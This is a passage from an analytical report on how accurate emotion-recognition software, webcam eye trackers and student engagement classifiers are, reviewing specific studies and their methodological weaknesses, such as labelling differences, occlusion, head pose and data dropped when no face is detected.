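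Differences in labelling also reduce accuracy on new faces. Each team wrote its own labelling rules, and *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2026 review, describes labels as varying with the annotator, the cultural context, the visible scene and the emotions annotators can choose from. Researchers even have to adjust the categories before they can compare datasets. Gaya-Morey and colleagues had to count "annoyed" and "grumpy" faces as anger, and "amusement" as happiness. A model that learned anger from furious faces may reasonably classify a grumpy face as neutral.

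Differences in labelling between datasets limit what a cross-dataset drop in accuracy can show. Suppose a model labels every face exactly as dataset A's annotators would, and those annotators would agree with dataset B's on 70% of B's images. The model would score 70% on B, even though it made no errors by A's standards. The 30-point drop shows that the model's score on A was a poor guide to its performance on B. It cannot show whether the model failed on new faces or the two groups of annotators applied different standards, or which group was right.

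Comparing with a model trained on B controls for B's general difficulty, including random labelling errors. *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) found low accuracy on AffectNet whichever of five datasets the model was trained on, and attributes this to AffectNet's noisy labels. But the comparison doesn't control for differences in labelling conventions, because the model trained on B could learn B's conventions. To separate these differences from the effect of new faces, both teams would have to label the same images. A small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive either, because two collections of web photographs, both labelled by strangers who saw only the face, could easily share the same mistakes.

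Accuracy on new faces also depends on where the training images come from. Suresh and colleagues got about 49% accuracy on RAF-DB when they trained their network on five laboratory datasets at a time, and 79% when they used five in-the-wild datasets. The in-the-wild models transferred better even to the laboratory sets. The obvious explanation is size, because all the laboratory sets together had about 3,100 training images. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also found that models trained on large internet collections generalise better. Neither result shows that internet photographs are better training data than the same number of laboratory ones.

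Video classifiers also lose accuracy on new datasets. In *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026), an expression model trained on one set of clips, DFEW, was 76% accurate on that set and 39% accurate on another, FERV39K. An action-unit model in the same paper went from an F1 of 66 on its own dataset to 47 on a new one. The paper attributes this smaller drop to the two action-unit datasets being closer in content and labels. That is plausible, because coders of muscle movements share a definition of each movement, but there is no common definition of a sad face. However, each drop compares one model's scores on different datasets, so some of the expression model's drop may be because FERV39K is harder.

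### Posed and spontaneous expressions

People who pose an expression on request tend to make the textbook version of it. Spontaneous expressions, such as reactions to a film or a task, are usually weaker and more mixed. Both laboratory and internet images can be posed or spontaneous. "In the wild" describes where a picture came from, and one in-the-wild dataset consists of film stills. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) counts recognisable actors in film scenes as posed, along with many faces in front of plain backgrounds. It also counts a smile as posed if the lip corners rise and the lips part but the cheeks do not lift.

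The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*. They ran FACET, a commercial classifier, on 3,812 clips of six emotions. It identified the labelled emotion in 70.3% of the posed clips and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones, where chance is 17%. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 97% across databases.

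Posed clips were also closer to the textbook pattern of muscle movements, and closeness to that pattern accounted for about a quarter of the variation in whether FACET was right. Faces in the spontaneous clips also tended to be smaller in the frame and moved more, so the 26-point gap isn't purely an effect of posing. Scores on posed and spontaneous databases overlapped a lot. FACET scored 58% on UT Dallas, a spontaneous database, and 34% on GEMEP, a posed one whose actors played out emotional scenarios instead of copying a standard face.

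### Commercial software against human observers

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested 14 people and eight products on 937 clips. The people chose the labelled emotion 72.5% of the time, while the products scored between 48% and 62%, with FACET the highest. On posed clips the best two products came close to the human observers, but most products did worse on spontaneous clips, which people also find harder.

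The spontaneous half of that test had 196 happy clips and only 3 angry ones, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 42% of the time. The people who built the database also labelled the clips using their own judgement, so the human observers were partly being scored on whether they see faces the way other humans do, which favours them over software. On the other hand, the observers could answer "no/other emotion", which was never correct, while the researchers always took the software's highest-scoring emotion as its answer.

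Krumhuber and colleagues found no human advantage. On 162 clips sampled from all 14 databases, 124 people averaged 65.1% and FACET scored 65.4%. They also made similar mistakes. People mistook fear for surprise in 28% of cases and FACET did so in 19%, and both sometimes labelled anger as disgust. But with so few clips, the margin of error on FACET's score is about 9 points either way, so this result doesn't contradict a human lead as large as Dupré and colleagues measured. *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions*, a further study from the same group, found the machine more accurate than people on posed, textbook expressions and as accurate on spontaneous ones.

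The ranking seems to depend on which clips the researchers choose, especially on how strong the expressions are. Dupré and colleagues cite a test of CERT, a forerunner of FACET, in which accuracy was 89% on intense, stereotypical expressions and 21% on subtle ones. Human observers scored 88% and 79%. The expressions of a person at a laptop are probably closer to the subtle ones most of the time.

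All of these products are now old. In the closest newer test, *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) ran AFFDEX, a widely used commercial system, on 250 spontaneous clips from five databases, with 50 clips for each of five emotions. AFFDEX scored 34.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised 94% of the happy clips, but only 24% each for surprise and disgust, 16% for fear and 14% for sadness. Those four average 19.5%, so the whole margin over guessing came from the happy clips.

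Even the result for happiness is weaker than it looks, because AFFDEX also output "happiness" for 85 of the 200 clips with other labels, including about 60% of those for fear and disgust. Only 36% of its "happiness" outputs were right. In an analysis of its outputs, a single action unit, the pulling up of the lip corners, had 74% of the total weight in predicting its happiness score, which suggests that AFFDEX was treating nearly any smile as happiness.

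Posed training data can't easily explain this failure, because the developers of AFFDEX had trained it on many spontaneous reactions to videos. Some of the errors may instead be in the labels. Most of the clips show people watching films chosen to provoke an emotion, and someone who watches a disgusting scene in a laboratory may be amused. The study had no human observers, so we don't know whether people would have done better on the same clips. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* puts typical recognition rates for spontaneous expressions at 15–65% for people and 50–70% for software, but these come from different studies with different clips, and AFFDEX fell well short of the software range.

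## How accurately can a webcam tell where someone is looking?

Gaze trackers are easier to check than expression classifiers because researchers can ask people to look at a dot on the screen and measure how far the tracker's estimate is from it. In a November 2026 test of 505 people using their own computers, a webcam tracker's estimates were off by 2.4 to 3.8 cm on average, depending on when and how the researchers measured. Laboratory trackers typically come within about half a centimetre.

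### From an eye image to a point on the screen

A typical laboratory tracker films the eye at high speed while shining infrared light at it. The light leaves a bright reflection on the cornea. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, and the tracker computes the angle of the eye from the two positions. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* describes this method for the EyeLink, a common research tracker, which takes up to 2,000 measurements a second.

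A webcam has no infrared lamp, so it depends on the light in the room, and it usually takes about 30 images a second. The eye movements it has to detect are also tiny. The eyeball has a radius of about 1.2 cm, so turning it by one degree moves the pupil by about 0.2 mm. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 70 cm at the distance of the face, the pupil moves by about a fifth of a pixel.

Webcam software therefore uses the whole image of the eye instead of measuring only the pupil. It turns that image into a list of numbers, called features, and calibration determines how these features map to positions on the screen.

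WebGazer, a free browser library that many researchers use, learns the mapping by ridge regression. For the horizontal position x, it chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(xᵢ − w·fᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where fᵢ is the list of features recorded while the user looked at dot i. The second term keeps the weights small, so that a handful of noisy images can't produce a wild mapping. It also pulls predictions towards the middle. With a single feature, measured from its average, every prediction shrinks by the factor 1/(1 + λ/Σfᵢ²). If λ is a tenth of Σfᵢ², the software places a dot 12 cm from the centre at 10.9 cm. Noise in the features has a similar effect.

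The mapping also becomes inaccurate when the user moves, which is one source of drift. If a user turns their head by 3° while looking at the same word, their eyes turn back by 3° to stay on it. Software that doesn't account for head movement would then shift its estimate by about 3 cm at a viewing distance of 60 cm. Some trackers correct for head position, and others pause the task until the user returns to their calibration position.

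### The Chiasm test

In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested Chiasm, a commercial tracker that uses a deep neural network to predict gaze from a single webcam image. Both co-founded the company that makes Chiasm and own shares in it, and the company paid for the study.

The participants first matched a rectangle on the screen to a standard identification card to measure the screen in centimetres. They calibrated the tracker on nine pulsating dots, then looked at the same nine positions again as a check. They had up to three attempts to get the average error down to 3 cm, and continued even if they never did. They next looked at 13 static dots, each shown for 1.5 seconds. They then played three one-minute rounds of a shooting game that encouraged them to move their heads, and looked at the 13 dots again.

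The error for a dot is the median distance between the estimates and the dot, and a person's score is the mean over all dots. A separate group of 101 people went through the same sequence with WebGazer, and Belopolsky and Perdreau compared them with 101 randomly chosen Chiasm users. These are the mean errors in centimetres:

| | Chiasm, full sample | Chiasm, 101 users | WebGazer, 101 users |
|---|---|---|---|
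| Nine pulsating dots, just after calibration | 2.39 | 2.18 | 4.51 |
| 13 static dots | 3.18 | 3.01 | 5.62 |
| 13 static dots after the game | 3.77 | 3.62 | 6.18 |

For comparison, a program that always predicted the centre of a laptop screen 30 cm wide and 17 cm high would be about 9 cm off on the 13 dots. Both trackers are more accurate than that, and Chiasm is much more accurate.

The first figure, 2.39 cm (about 2.3° at 60 cm), is the paper's headline figure, but it is probably too favourable. Belopolsky and Perdreau attribute the rise to 3.18 cm to the static dots, which hold people's attention less well than pulsating ones. But participants also stopped calibrating as soon as a check came in at 3 cm or less, which favoured lucky results, so a second measurement would be worse on average even if nothing had changed. The 3.18 cm figure is a better guide to what a user can expect. The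 roughly 9% of participants who never passed did much worse. The published averages imply an error of about 5 cm for them on the nine-dot check.

The further rise to 3.77 cm may come from head movement, the passing of time or fatigue. No group sat still for three minutes, so the study can't separate these causes. Participants also put their faces back into an oval on the camera image before the last test, which probably removed some of the drift that an ordinary user would have.

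Most of the error is a steady offset. A person's estimates for one dot scattered by about 1 cm around their average, so looking at the dot for longer wouldn't help much. Averaging over people helps more, because one person's estimates may be too far left and another's too far right. The whole sample's typical estimate of a dot's position moved by only 0.37 cm between the two 13-dot tests. A map of where a crowd looked can therefore be fairly stable even when the record for any one person is several centimetres out.

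Averaging across people doesn't remove the bias towards the centre, because most people's estimates are off in the same direction. When people looked at dots at the edges of the screen, Chiasm's estimates were too close to the centre, and WebGazer's showed a similar pattern. A website owner who used such a tracker would tend to overestimate how much people look at the middle of a page and underestimate how much they look at menus and corner advertisements.

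### Is WebGazer really that much worse?

The gap of more than 2 cm is too large to be chance, but the comparison is between trackers combined with their calibration methods, and WebGazer users calibrated by clicking on dots. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to a tracker. The WebGazer users were a separate sample, though the two samples looked similar in age, region and use of glasses.

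WebGazer did better than Chiasm on one measure, the distance between successive estimates, which was 0.79 cm on the nine dots against Chiasm's 1.26 cm. Belopolsky and Perdreau attribute this to over-smoothing. A low score on this measure doesn't show that a tracker is accurate, because one that always reported the centre of the screen would get a perfect score of zero.

Other WebGazer results vary widely. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) used it in a national sample and found a median error of 3.72°, against 0.76° in the laboratory. The paper measured error as the distance between a viewer's average gaze position and where everyone else looked on the same image, so it includes real differences between viewers.

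Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, measured mean errors of about 10° to 14° for 20 people on one laptop. They used the 2016 version of WebGazer and a single click per calibration dot. Even with 18 calibration dots and five seconds per target, the average error was 7.6 cm on a screen 29 cm wide. If the targets were spread evenly, always guessing the centre of the screen would have given an average error of about 9 cm. WebGazer can therefore range from useful to nearly useless, depending on the version and the calibration.

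### Glasses, narrow eyes and dim rooms

Glasses made Chiasm less accurate in all three tests. The error was 2.90 cm with glasses and 2.36 cm without on the first check, and 4.95 cm with glasses and 3.73 cm without after the game. Software that identified wearers from the camera images found only 42 among the 505 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. iMotions' *WebET 3.0 Validation Study* (2023), a company report on another commercial tracker, also found larger errors among people with glasses. In a controlled test of an earlier version, iMotions re-recorded five people wearing glasses, and the webcam tracker was off by 3.6° on average, compared with 0.9° for a screen-based eye tracker.

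Chiasm's error was also larger when the eyes were less open. Belopolsky and Perdreau measured this with the eye aspect ratio, roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width. They multiplied their regression slope by the full range of ratios in their sample (0.18 to 0.40) and got a difference in error of about 1.6 cm. The regression is weak support for that figure because it gave each participant a separate baseline. The slope therefore describes how error changed when the same person's eyes opened or narrowed between tests. It doesn't show how people with naturally narrow eyes compare with others.

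The same design weakens their most reassuring result, that the brightness of the face and its contrast with the background had no reliable effect. The session lasted about 14 minutes, and the light in a room seldom changes much in that time. Even if small changes within a session have no effect, people who sit in the dark throughout could still have much larger errors. iMotions compared people in different rooms and found no significant difference, but it relied on their own descriptions of the lighting. Before making these comparisons, it also removed the 20 of its 255 participants with errors above 5.5°, which would have hidden the effect of bad light if it mainly causes occasional very large errors.

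For age and region, Belopolsky and Perdreau did compare different people, and found no reliable differences on the first check. But some groups were small, with only 22 participants from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, compared with 199 from Europe. Their statistics imply a spread of errors of about 1.3 cm, which gives a comparison between these two regions a margin of error of about 0.6 cm either way. They could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one for glasses.

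Belopolsky and Perdreau deliberately kept people who failed calibration, whom many studies exclude. But the session ended if the tracker failed to start, and they counted dropouts only from the first 13-dot test. The paper doesn't report how many people left before then. Some may have had a blocked camera or an unsuitable browser, and others a face or a room that the software couldn't handle. If the second group was large, the results for light, age and region describe only the people for whom the tracker already worked.

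### How much data survives in other studies

Webcam eye-tracking studies can lose many of their participants. In *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments*, Saxena, Fink and Lange (2023) recorded webcam video of 118 people at home but excluded 53 because of uneven frame rates, undetected faces or missing files, leaving 65. They had recruited only people aged 18 to 35 who weren't wearing glasses.

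On this favourable sample, three neural networks had average errors of 2.44°, 3.40° and 3.70°. A laboratory eye tracker, the EyeLink, had an average error of 0.57° on a very similar task in an earlier study. The best network, FAZE, processed only about one image per second, so it had to run after the session.

Belopolsky and Perdreau's study of Chiasm and Saxena and colleagues' study of FAZE don't show which tracker is more accurate. Belopolsky and Perdreau write that Chiasm outperformed FAZE, with an error of 2.28° against 2.44°. But the 2.28° comes from pulsating dots shown just after calibration, while Saxena and colleagues used static targets. Chiasm's error on static dots is about 3.0° at 60 cm. However, Chiasm's sample included people with glasses and people who had failed calibration, which may have raised its error.

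iMotions reported a median error of 2.08°, with 70% of its participants below 3°. This looks slightly better than Chiasm's result, but a median ignores how bad the worst cases are, and Belopolsky and Perdreau report means. iMotions also had to assume a viewing distance for everyone. On a separate task, fewer participants had detectable looks at targets near the bottom of the screen, possibly because the eyelids cover more of the eye when people look down. The number also fell towards the end of the session.

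Lau and Kasneci (2026), in *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, reviewed 40 studies of webcam and crowdsourced eye tracking and reported typical errors of 3° to 4.5°. They then analysed data from 205 people who used the RealEye tracker during an interview with an AI avatar. Longer sessions, narrower browser windows and Windows computers were associated with lower data quality grades.

These grades are a poor substitute for measured accuracy. RealEye calculates them from the sampling rate, gaps in the data and similar signals, and doesn't give researchers each participant's gaze error, so a recording could be complete and smooth but still 5 cm off. The finding about session length is also hard to interpret, because the statistical model held the number of detected fixations (moments when the gaze rests in one place) constant. Among people with the same number of fixations, a longer session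 means fewer per minute, which could just reflect a patchy recording.

### A page of text and a slide with four regions

Whether an error of 3 cm matters depends on what is on the screen. *Measuring Browser Webcam Gaze Honestly* (2026) gives a window size of about 30 cm wide and 17 cm high for a 14-inch laptop. A window that size could show a page of text with letters 0.2 cm wide and lines 0.6 cm apart, or a slide divided into four equal regions, each about 15 by 8.6 cm.

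In the text, an error of 3.18 cm spans 16 letters, or about three words, if it is all horizontal, and five lines if it is all vertical.

For the slide, suppose that people look equally often at every part of a region, and that the error has a fixed length e and a random direction. Estimates that fall off the screen count towards the nearest region. A shift of s cm towards a border moves every look within s cm of that border into the next region. On average over all directions, the shift towards a given border is e/π. For regions of width w and height h, the share of looks assigned to the wrong region is then

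(e/π)(1/w + 1/h) − e²/(4πwh),

where the last term avoids counting looks that cross both borders twice. This gives:

| Tracker and test | Error (cm) | In letters | In lines | Looks in the right region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory EyeLink | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 97% |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.39 | 12 | 4 | 86% |
| Chiasm, static dots | 3.18 | 16 | 5 | 82% |
| Chiasm, after the game | 3.77 | 19 | 6 | 79% |
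| WebGazer, static dots | 5.62 | 28 | 9 | 69% |
| WebGazer, after the game | 6.18 | 31 | 10 | 66% |

The formula is crude but fits real data well. Saxena and colleagues showed people a pattern in various places on screen and checked whether the estimated gaze fell in the correct quarter of the screen. It did in 88%, 80% and 78% of cases for their three networks, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The formula predicts 86%, 80% and 79% from the networks' average errors.

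In their tests, accuracy also fell quickly as the regions got smaller. With 16 regions instead of four, the best network was right 65% of the time and the other two less than half the time. The networks distinguished the left half of the screen from the right in 94% to 98% of cases, and the top from the bottom in 82% to 89%. On a slide designed for webcam tracking, it is therefore better to place the two things being compared side by side, with a gap between them.

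With an error of 2 to 4 cm, a tracker can usually identify which large picture or which quarter of a slide a person is looking at, but not which word they are reading, and often not which paragraph. With an error of 5 to 6 cm, it can still reasonably be used to distinguish left from right for one person, but its estimate of which quarter of the screen they are looking at is doubtful. Errors also repeat, so if someone's estimates are always 3 cm too low, the tracker will keep recording a look at the lower part of a top region as a look at the region below.

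Researchers can answer finer questions with webcam data when they average it across a group. *The validation of online webcam-based eye-tracking* (Van der Cruyssen, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2023) replicated three well-known effects with WebGazer, including people's preference for looking at new pictures over familiar ones. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* (Slim, Kandel and colleagues, 2024) compared WebGazer with an infrared tracker and with people coding the webcam video by hand, and found WebGazer less accurate for short, subtle effects.

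Webcams can even be used for reading research if the text is large enough. In *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) used a webcam tracker from the company Labvanced. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023) had measured the tracker's average error as 1.4° in the laboratory, in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*. Serrano-Carot and colleagues therefore made each letter 1.46° wide, so a sentence of about 12 words filled three or four lines across the whole screen.

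When readers were recorded with the webcam and an EyeLink at the same time, the average horizontal difference between the two was only 0.25°, because errors to the left and right cancelled out. The standard deviation was 5.08°, more than the width of three of the very large letters used. Yet a further experiment with 66 people at home still found that readers look longer at rare words than at common ones. Detecting this effect reliably would take an estimated 60 or so people reading 60 sentences each.

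A tutoring program that checks whether one student has skipped one sentence can't average over many people. The same problem affects attempts to detect mind wandering from a single reader's webcam gaze, and people can also look at a text without taking it in. Other products warn when a student looks away from the screen. Every target in the Chiasm test was on the screen, so its errors in centimetres don't show how often a tracker would mistake a glance at a phone for a look at the bottom of the page.

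## What do lighting, cameras, head pose and covered faces do to the measurement?

Poor light, a turned head or a hand on the face can stop the software from finding a face, and then it returns no score. Often, though, it finds the face but measures it wrongly, and returns a score that looks no different from a correct one.

In *emg2face*, Abey, Greening and colleagues (2026) filmed one person making facial movements with and without a sleep mask over the eyes and forehead. They analysed the video with MediaPipe, a free Google program that locates 478 points on a face. With the mask on, MediaPipe still reported a face in 99% of frames and placed the eyes and brows on the fabric. The tracked eyes never blinked, although the person was cued to close their eyes 12 times. The tracked brows rose by 1.0 mm during brow raises, compared with 2.3 mm without the mask, although electrodes on the forehead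 indicated that the person was raising their brows about as far in both cases. A drowsiness detector that relied on these points could classify a sleeping person as awake.

Few people wear a sleep mask at a laptop, but the same thing can happen with ordinary coverings. Landmark detectors generally output a full set of points for every face they find, so they have to guess the hidden ones from the rest of the face. These are the likely effects of common conditions, judging from how the pipeline works and from the tests below:

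| Condition | Where the error enters | What the software returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dim room, or a window behind the user | The image, which is dark, noisy or blurred | Usually a score, but nothing if the face is too dark |
| Light from one side | Landmarks and action units, because shadows resemble folds in the skin | A score |
| Distant face, low resolution or heavy compression | The image, then landmarks and action units | Usually a score |
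| Turned head, or a camera off to one side | Landmarks, then action units | A score at small angles, often nothing at large ones |
| Hand on the face | Face detection or landmarks | Either |
| Face mask | Landmarks around the mouth | Often a score based on guessed points |
| Headscarf or hair | Landmarks along the jaw or brows | Usually a score |

Ordinary benchmark scores can't separate the effects of lighting, cameras, head pose and covered faces. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* points out that lighting and head pose are fixed in laboratory datasets, while in internet datasets head pose, resolution and how much of the face is covered all vary at once. To measure one effect, researchers have to change one condition and keep the rest constant.

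### Covered faces

Covering part of the face causes errors early in the pipeline. According to *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (2018), a survey, it leads to misplaced features and badly aligned faces. *Facial Action Unit Detection on ICU Data for Pain Assessment* (2020) explains that OpenFace estimates action units partly from facial landmarks, so wrong landmarks produce wrong action units. On images of intensive-care patients, OpenFace had particular trouble with parted lips and dropped jaws. But these images differed from its training data in lighting, head position and covering, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

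In *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) found that hands, glasses or a second face in the background can cause an expression classifier to use the wrong parts of the picture. Training collections contain few naturally covered faces, so developers often paste rectangles over uncovered ones. Zhai and colleagues argue that rectangles are a poor substitute for real masks and hands, and have built Occlu-FER, a test collection of faces with real coverings.

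Covering the face affects recognition of some expressions more than others. *Leaving Some Facial Features Behind* (2024) compared models trained on FER-2013 images with the main facial landmarks covered to models trained on the original images. With covered faces, accuracy was about 60% lower for happiness but only about 10% lower for fear, and it was slightly higher for sadness. Classifiers usually recognise happiness best, so its accuracy has further to fall. Because the models tested on covered faces had also been trained on them, a model trained only on uncovered faces might do even worse.

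### Turned heads

*Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (2021) reports a controlled test of camera angle. Twelve Japanese volunteers copied photographs of six emotional expressions while four cameras filmed them at once, from the front and from 15°, 30° and 45° to the side. The researchers then compared the action units that three programs detected in these 72 expressions with those that two certified coders recorded.

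OpenFace was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy declined gradually as the angle grew. FaceReader's accuracy was stable up to 30° and dropped sharply at 45°. The free toolkit Py-Feat was about equally accurate at every angle but the least accurate overall, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a program.

Geometry helps explain why 45° is so much harder. A flat surface looks 3% narrower when turned by 15°, 13% narrower at 30° and 29% narrower at 45°. The far side of the face also starts to disappear behind the nose and cheek.

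FaceReader also returned no data for 1 of the 72 images at 15°, 3 at 30° and 12 at 45°, though it processed all 72 from the front. Its poor result at 45° therefore covers only the 60 images it could process. A fourth program, AFAR, gave reliable intensities for only 16 of the 72 images at 45°, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

At a 45° angle, OpenFace still detected pulled lip corners and parted lips well, but it got worse at detecting dimples, lowered lip corners and tightened lips. When a student turns to a neighbour, it may therefore still detect a broad smile but miss subtler mouth movements.

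The test used still, posed faces and only sideways angles, but a student reading notes tilts their head down. The competition *FERA 2017* (2017) covered more angles by generating nine views from each 3D recording, so that only the viewpoint changed. The organisers' baseline left a lot of room for improvement. Hu and colleagues trained the newer OpenFace 3.0 on data with varied head poses, lighting and resolutions, so the 2021 figures may overstate its losses.

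### Blur, darkness and small faces

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested their small expression classifier on images altered in one way at a time. The classifier, rebuilt from one in an art installation, labels faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. Its accuracy was 68.2% overall but 54.9% on blurred images. It stayed above 66% with every other alteration, including darkening, added noise and shapes that imitated headscarves, caps and strands of hair.

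These results are probably too favourable, because the training images had the same alterations. The imitation headscarves were also simple shapes, with the drawbacks that Zhai and colleagues describe. Darkening a sharp photograph leaves its edges in place, but a real webcam in a dim room may lengthen its exposure to collect more light. This can blur a moving face, and blur was the one alteration that did serious damage. In a thirtieth-of-a-second exposure, a head moving at 10 cm per second travels 3.3 mm, more than the 2.3 mm brow raises in the sleep-mask experiment.

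Even in a bright room, a camera that automatically sets exposure for the whole picture may leave a face almost black in front of a window. Compression discards fine detail, such as the small wrinkles that help to identify some action units. None of these tests varied exposure or compression on its own, so the size of either effect is unclear.

Users couldn't reliably detect the classifier's errors from its confidence scores. Autischer and colleagues report a prediction confidence of 78.7%, which they count as an improvement on an earlier model's 27%. But if the 78.7% is an average over the test images, the classifier's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

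Blur can also increase one kind of error much more than another. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) reports tests of networks that classify eyes as open or closed, a common step in drowsiness detection. One network, MobileNetV3-Large, had a macro-F1 of 0.97 with mild blur, 0.94 with moderate blur and 0.87 with severe blur. Its error rate for one of the two eye states rose from 5% to 35%, while the rate for the other stayed below 1%. Another network, EfficientNet-B0, scored almost the same with mild blur but 0.93 with severe blur, so a test on fairly clear images would have shown little difference between the two networks.

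Distance from the camera matters because facial movements are small. If an image 640 pixels wide covers 70 cm at the user's face, a brow raise of 2.3 mm moves the brow by about two pixels. If the user sits twice as far away, the brow moves by about one pixel, so a landmark error of one pixel is as large as the movement.

### How often is there a usable face?

Detecting a face is relatively easy when a person is alone at a screen. Bishay (2026), in *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale*, ran three programs on 7,805 videos of people watching advertisements. AFFDEX and OpenFace found a face in about 95% of frames, and LibreFace in 83%. Bishay works for iMotions and was testing a product, AFFDEX, against two free alternatives, but found the same detection rate for OpenFace as for AFFDEX.

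Faces are much harder to measure in classrooms. Rajarathinam, Palaguachi and Kang (2024), in *Enhancing Multimodal Learning Analytics*, filmed two groups of university students working together on laptops, a group of four with a 360-degree camera and a group of three with an ordinary camera on a tripod. OpenFace obtained what the researchers call high-quality features in 33.17% of frames from the 360-degree camera. The paper reports 8.34% for the tripod camera, but its own counts, 6,215 of 120,504 frames, give 5.16%, the figure in the team's later journal article, *360-Degree Cameras vs Traditional Cameras in Multimodal Learning Analytics*.

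These rates are low partly because a frame counted only if OpenFace detected every student in the group with a confidence of at least 0.75. If all the students in a group were equally easy to detect, and detection failed independently for each, then each student would have been detected at that confidence in about 76% of frames with the 360-degree camera (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33) and 37% with the tripod camera (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The difference can't be attributed to the cameras alone, since the groups contained different people in different seats.

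The results for the same videos are very different under a looser criterion. OpenFace detected at least one face, at any confidence above zero, in 99% of frames from the 360-degree camera and 96% from the tripod. A 96% detection rate therefore means little unless we also know whose face the software detected and how well it measured that face.

Giving each student a webcam helps, but the software still misses many faces. In a study published in 2016, researchers put $30 webcams on the monitors of a school computer room and filmed 137 students playing a physics game. Trained observers in the room made 1,767 judgements of the students' emotional states, but the software couldn't register a face for about 35% of those judgements. The students fidgeted, touched their faces and talked to each other, and some sat in poor light.

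The share of judgements with usable data there also depended on how much video the researchers used for each one. About 57% of the judgements had usable data in the preceding 3 seconds, and about 74% had it in the preceding 12. A longer window is more likely to contain some good frames, but these may come from before the student turned away rather than from the moment the observer judged.

### Why missing frames bias the results

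The software tends to lose the faces of students who move, talk or look away, and these are often the students an attention detector is supposed to find. The missing data can therefore bias the results, whereas faces missing at random would only leave researchers with less data.

Suppose observers label 1,000 moments, and students are off task in 300 of them. The software finds no usable face in 350 moments (35%), made up of 180 off-task moments and 170 on-task ones. In the remaining 650, the classifier catches 70% of the off-task moments and wrongly flags 20% of the on-task ones:

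| | Off task | On task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable face, classifier right | 84 | 424 | 508 |
| Usable face, classifier wrong | 36 | 106 | 142 |
| No usable face | 180 | 170 | 350 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A researcher who drops the unusable moments would report an accuracy of 508/650, or 78%, and a recall of 70%. But the classifier detected only 84 of all 300 off-task moments, or 28%. Students would also seem more attentive than they were, because only 18% of the usable moments are off-task, compared with 30% of all moments.

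Treating a missing face as "on task" would make the system right in 508 + 170 = 678 of the 1,000 moments, or 68%, which is still below the 70% achieved by a rule that never flags anyone. Without labels for the moments when the face is missing, the researcher could say only that accuracy over all 1,000 would lie between 51% (if the system were wrong in all of those moments) and 86% (if it were right in all of them).

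The numbers in this example are invented, but real data show the same tendency. Mind wandering made up 42% of the clips that Bühler and colleagues dropped because the software found no face, compared with 30% of all their data. They dropped only 2% of their clips, so the imbalance hardly affected their results. A study of infants interacting with a robot compared a model that used only the face with one that also used the body. The two did equally well on data where the software had extracted the features with high confidence, but the face-only model did worse on the whole dataset.

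Bishay scored action units only on frames where all three programs had found a face. This makes the comparison between programs fairer, but it removes between 17% and 27% of the frames. The excluded frames are probably harder than average, so the resulting accuracies are likely to be too high for the videos as a whole.

Researchers can at least mark lost data as missing. *VIP-MINGLE* (2026), a collection of recorded conversations, does this for frames where OpenFace failed, instead of filling them with estimates. Researchers can also add data that doesn't depend on the face. In the school computer room, records of what students did in the game were available for 94% of the observers' judgements. A detector that combined these records with the video covered 98%, with almost the same accuracy as one that used only the face.

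A missing face can also be a useful signal. In the worked example, flagging every moment without a usable face would catch 60% of the off-task moments, and 51% of the flags would be right. The classifier catches 28%, and 44% of its flags are right. But this rule would also flag people whose faces the software tends to miss, even when they were paying attention.

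## How well do engagement classifiers work on students they have not seen?

Bosch, D’Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-enabled Classrooms*, used the recordings from the school computer room to build six classifiers, one for off-task behaviour and five for emotional states. The labels were the judgements of observers in the room. The researchers trained on a random two-thirds of the 137 students, tested on the rest and repeated this 150 times, so every result is for students the classifier had not seen.

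ROC-AUC was above chance in all six cases. But every classifier was less accurate than a rule that always gives the commonest answer:

| State | Base rate | ROC-AUC | Accuracy | Always the commonest answer | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delight | 2.9% | 0.867 | 83% | 97% | 11% |
| Off task | 4.6% | 0.816 | 81% | 95% | 15% |
| Engagement | 74.7% | 0.679 | 64% | 75% | 83% |
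| Confusion | 2.7% | 0.649 | 74% | 97% | 4% |
| Frustration | 14.3% | 0.631 | 62% | 86% | 21% |
| Boredom | 4.1% | 0.610 | 64% | 96% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the published hit rates, false-alarm rates and base rates. In 1,000 checks with a usable face, the student would be off task in 46. The classifier would catch 30 of these and also flag 172 checks in which the student was working, so a teacher who acted on every flag would be wrong about six times out of seven.

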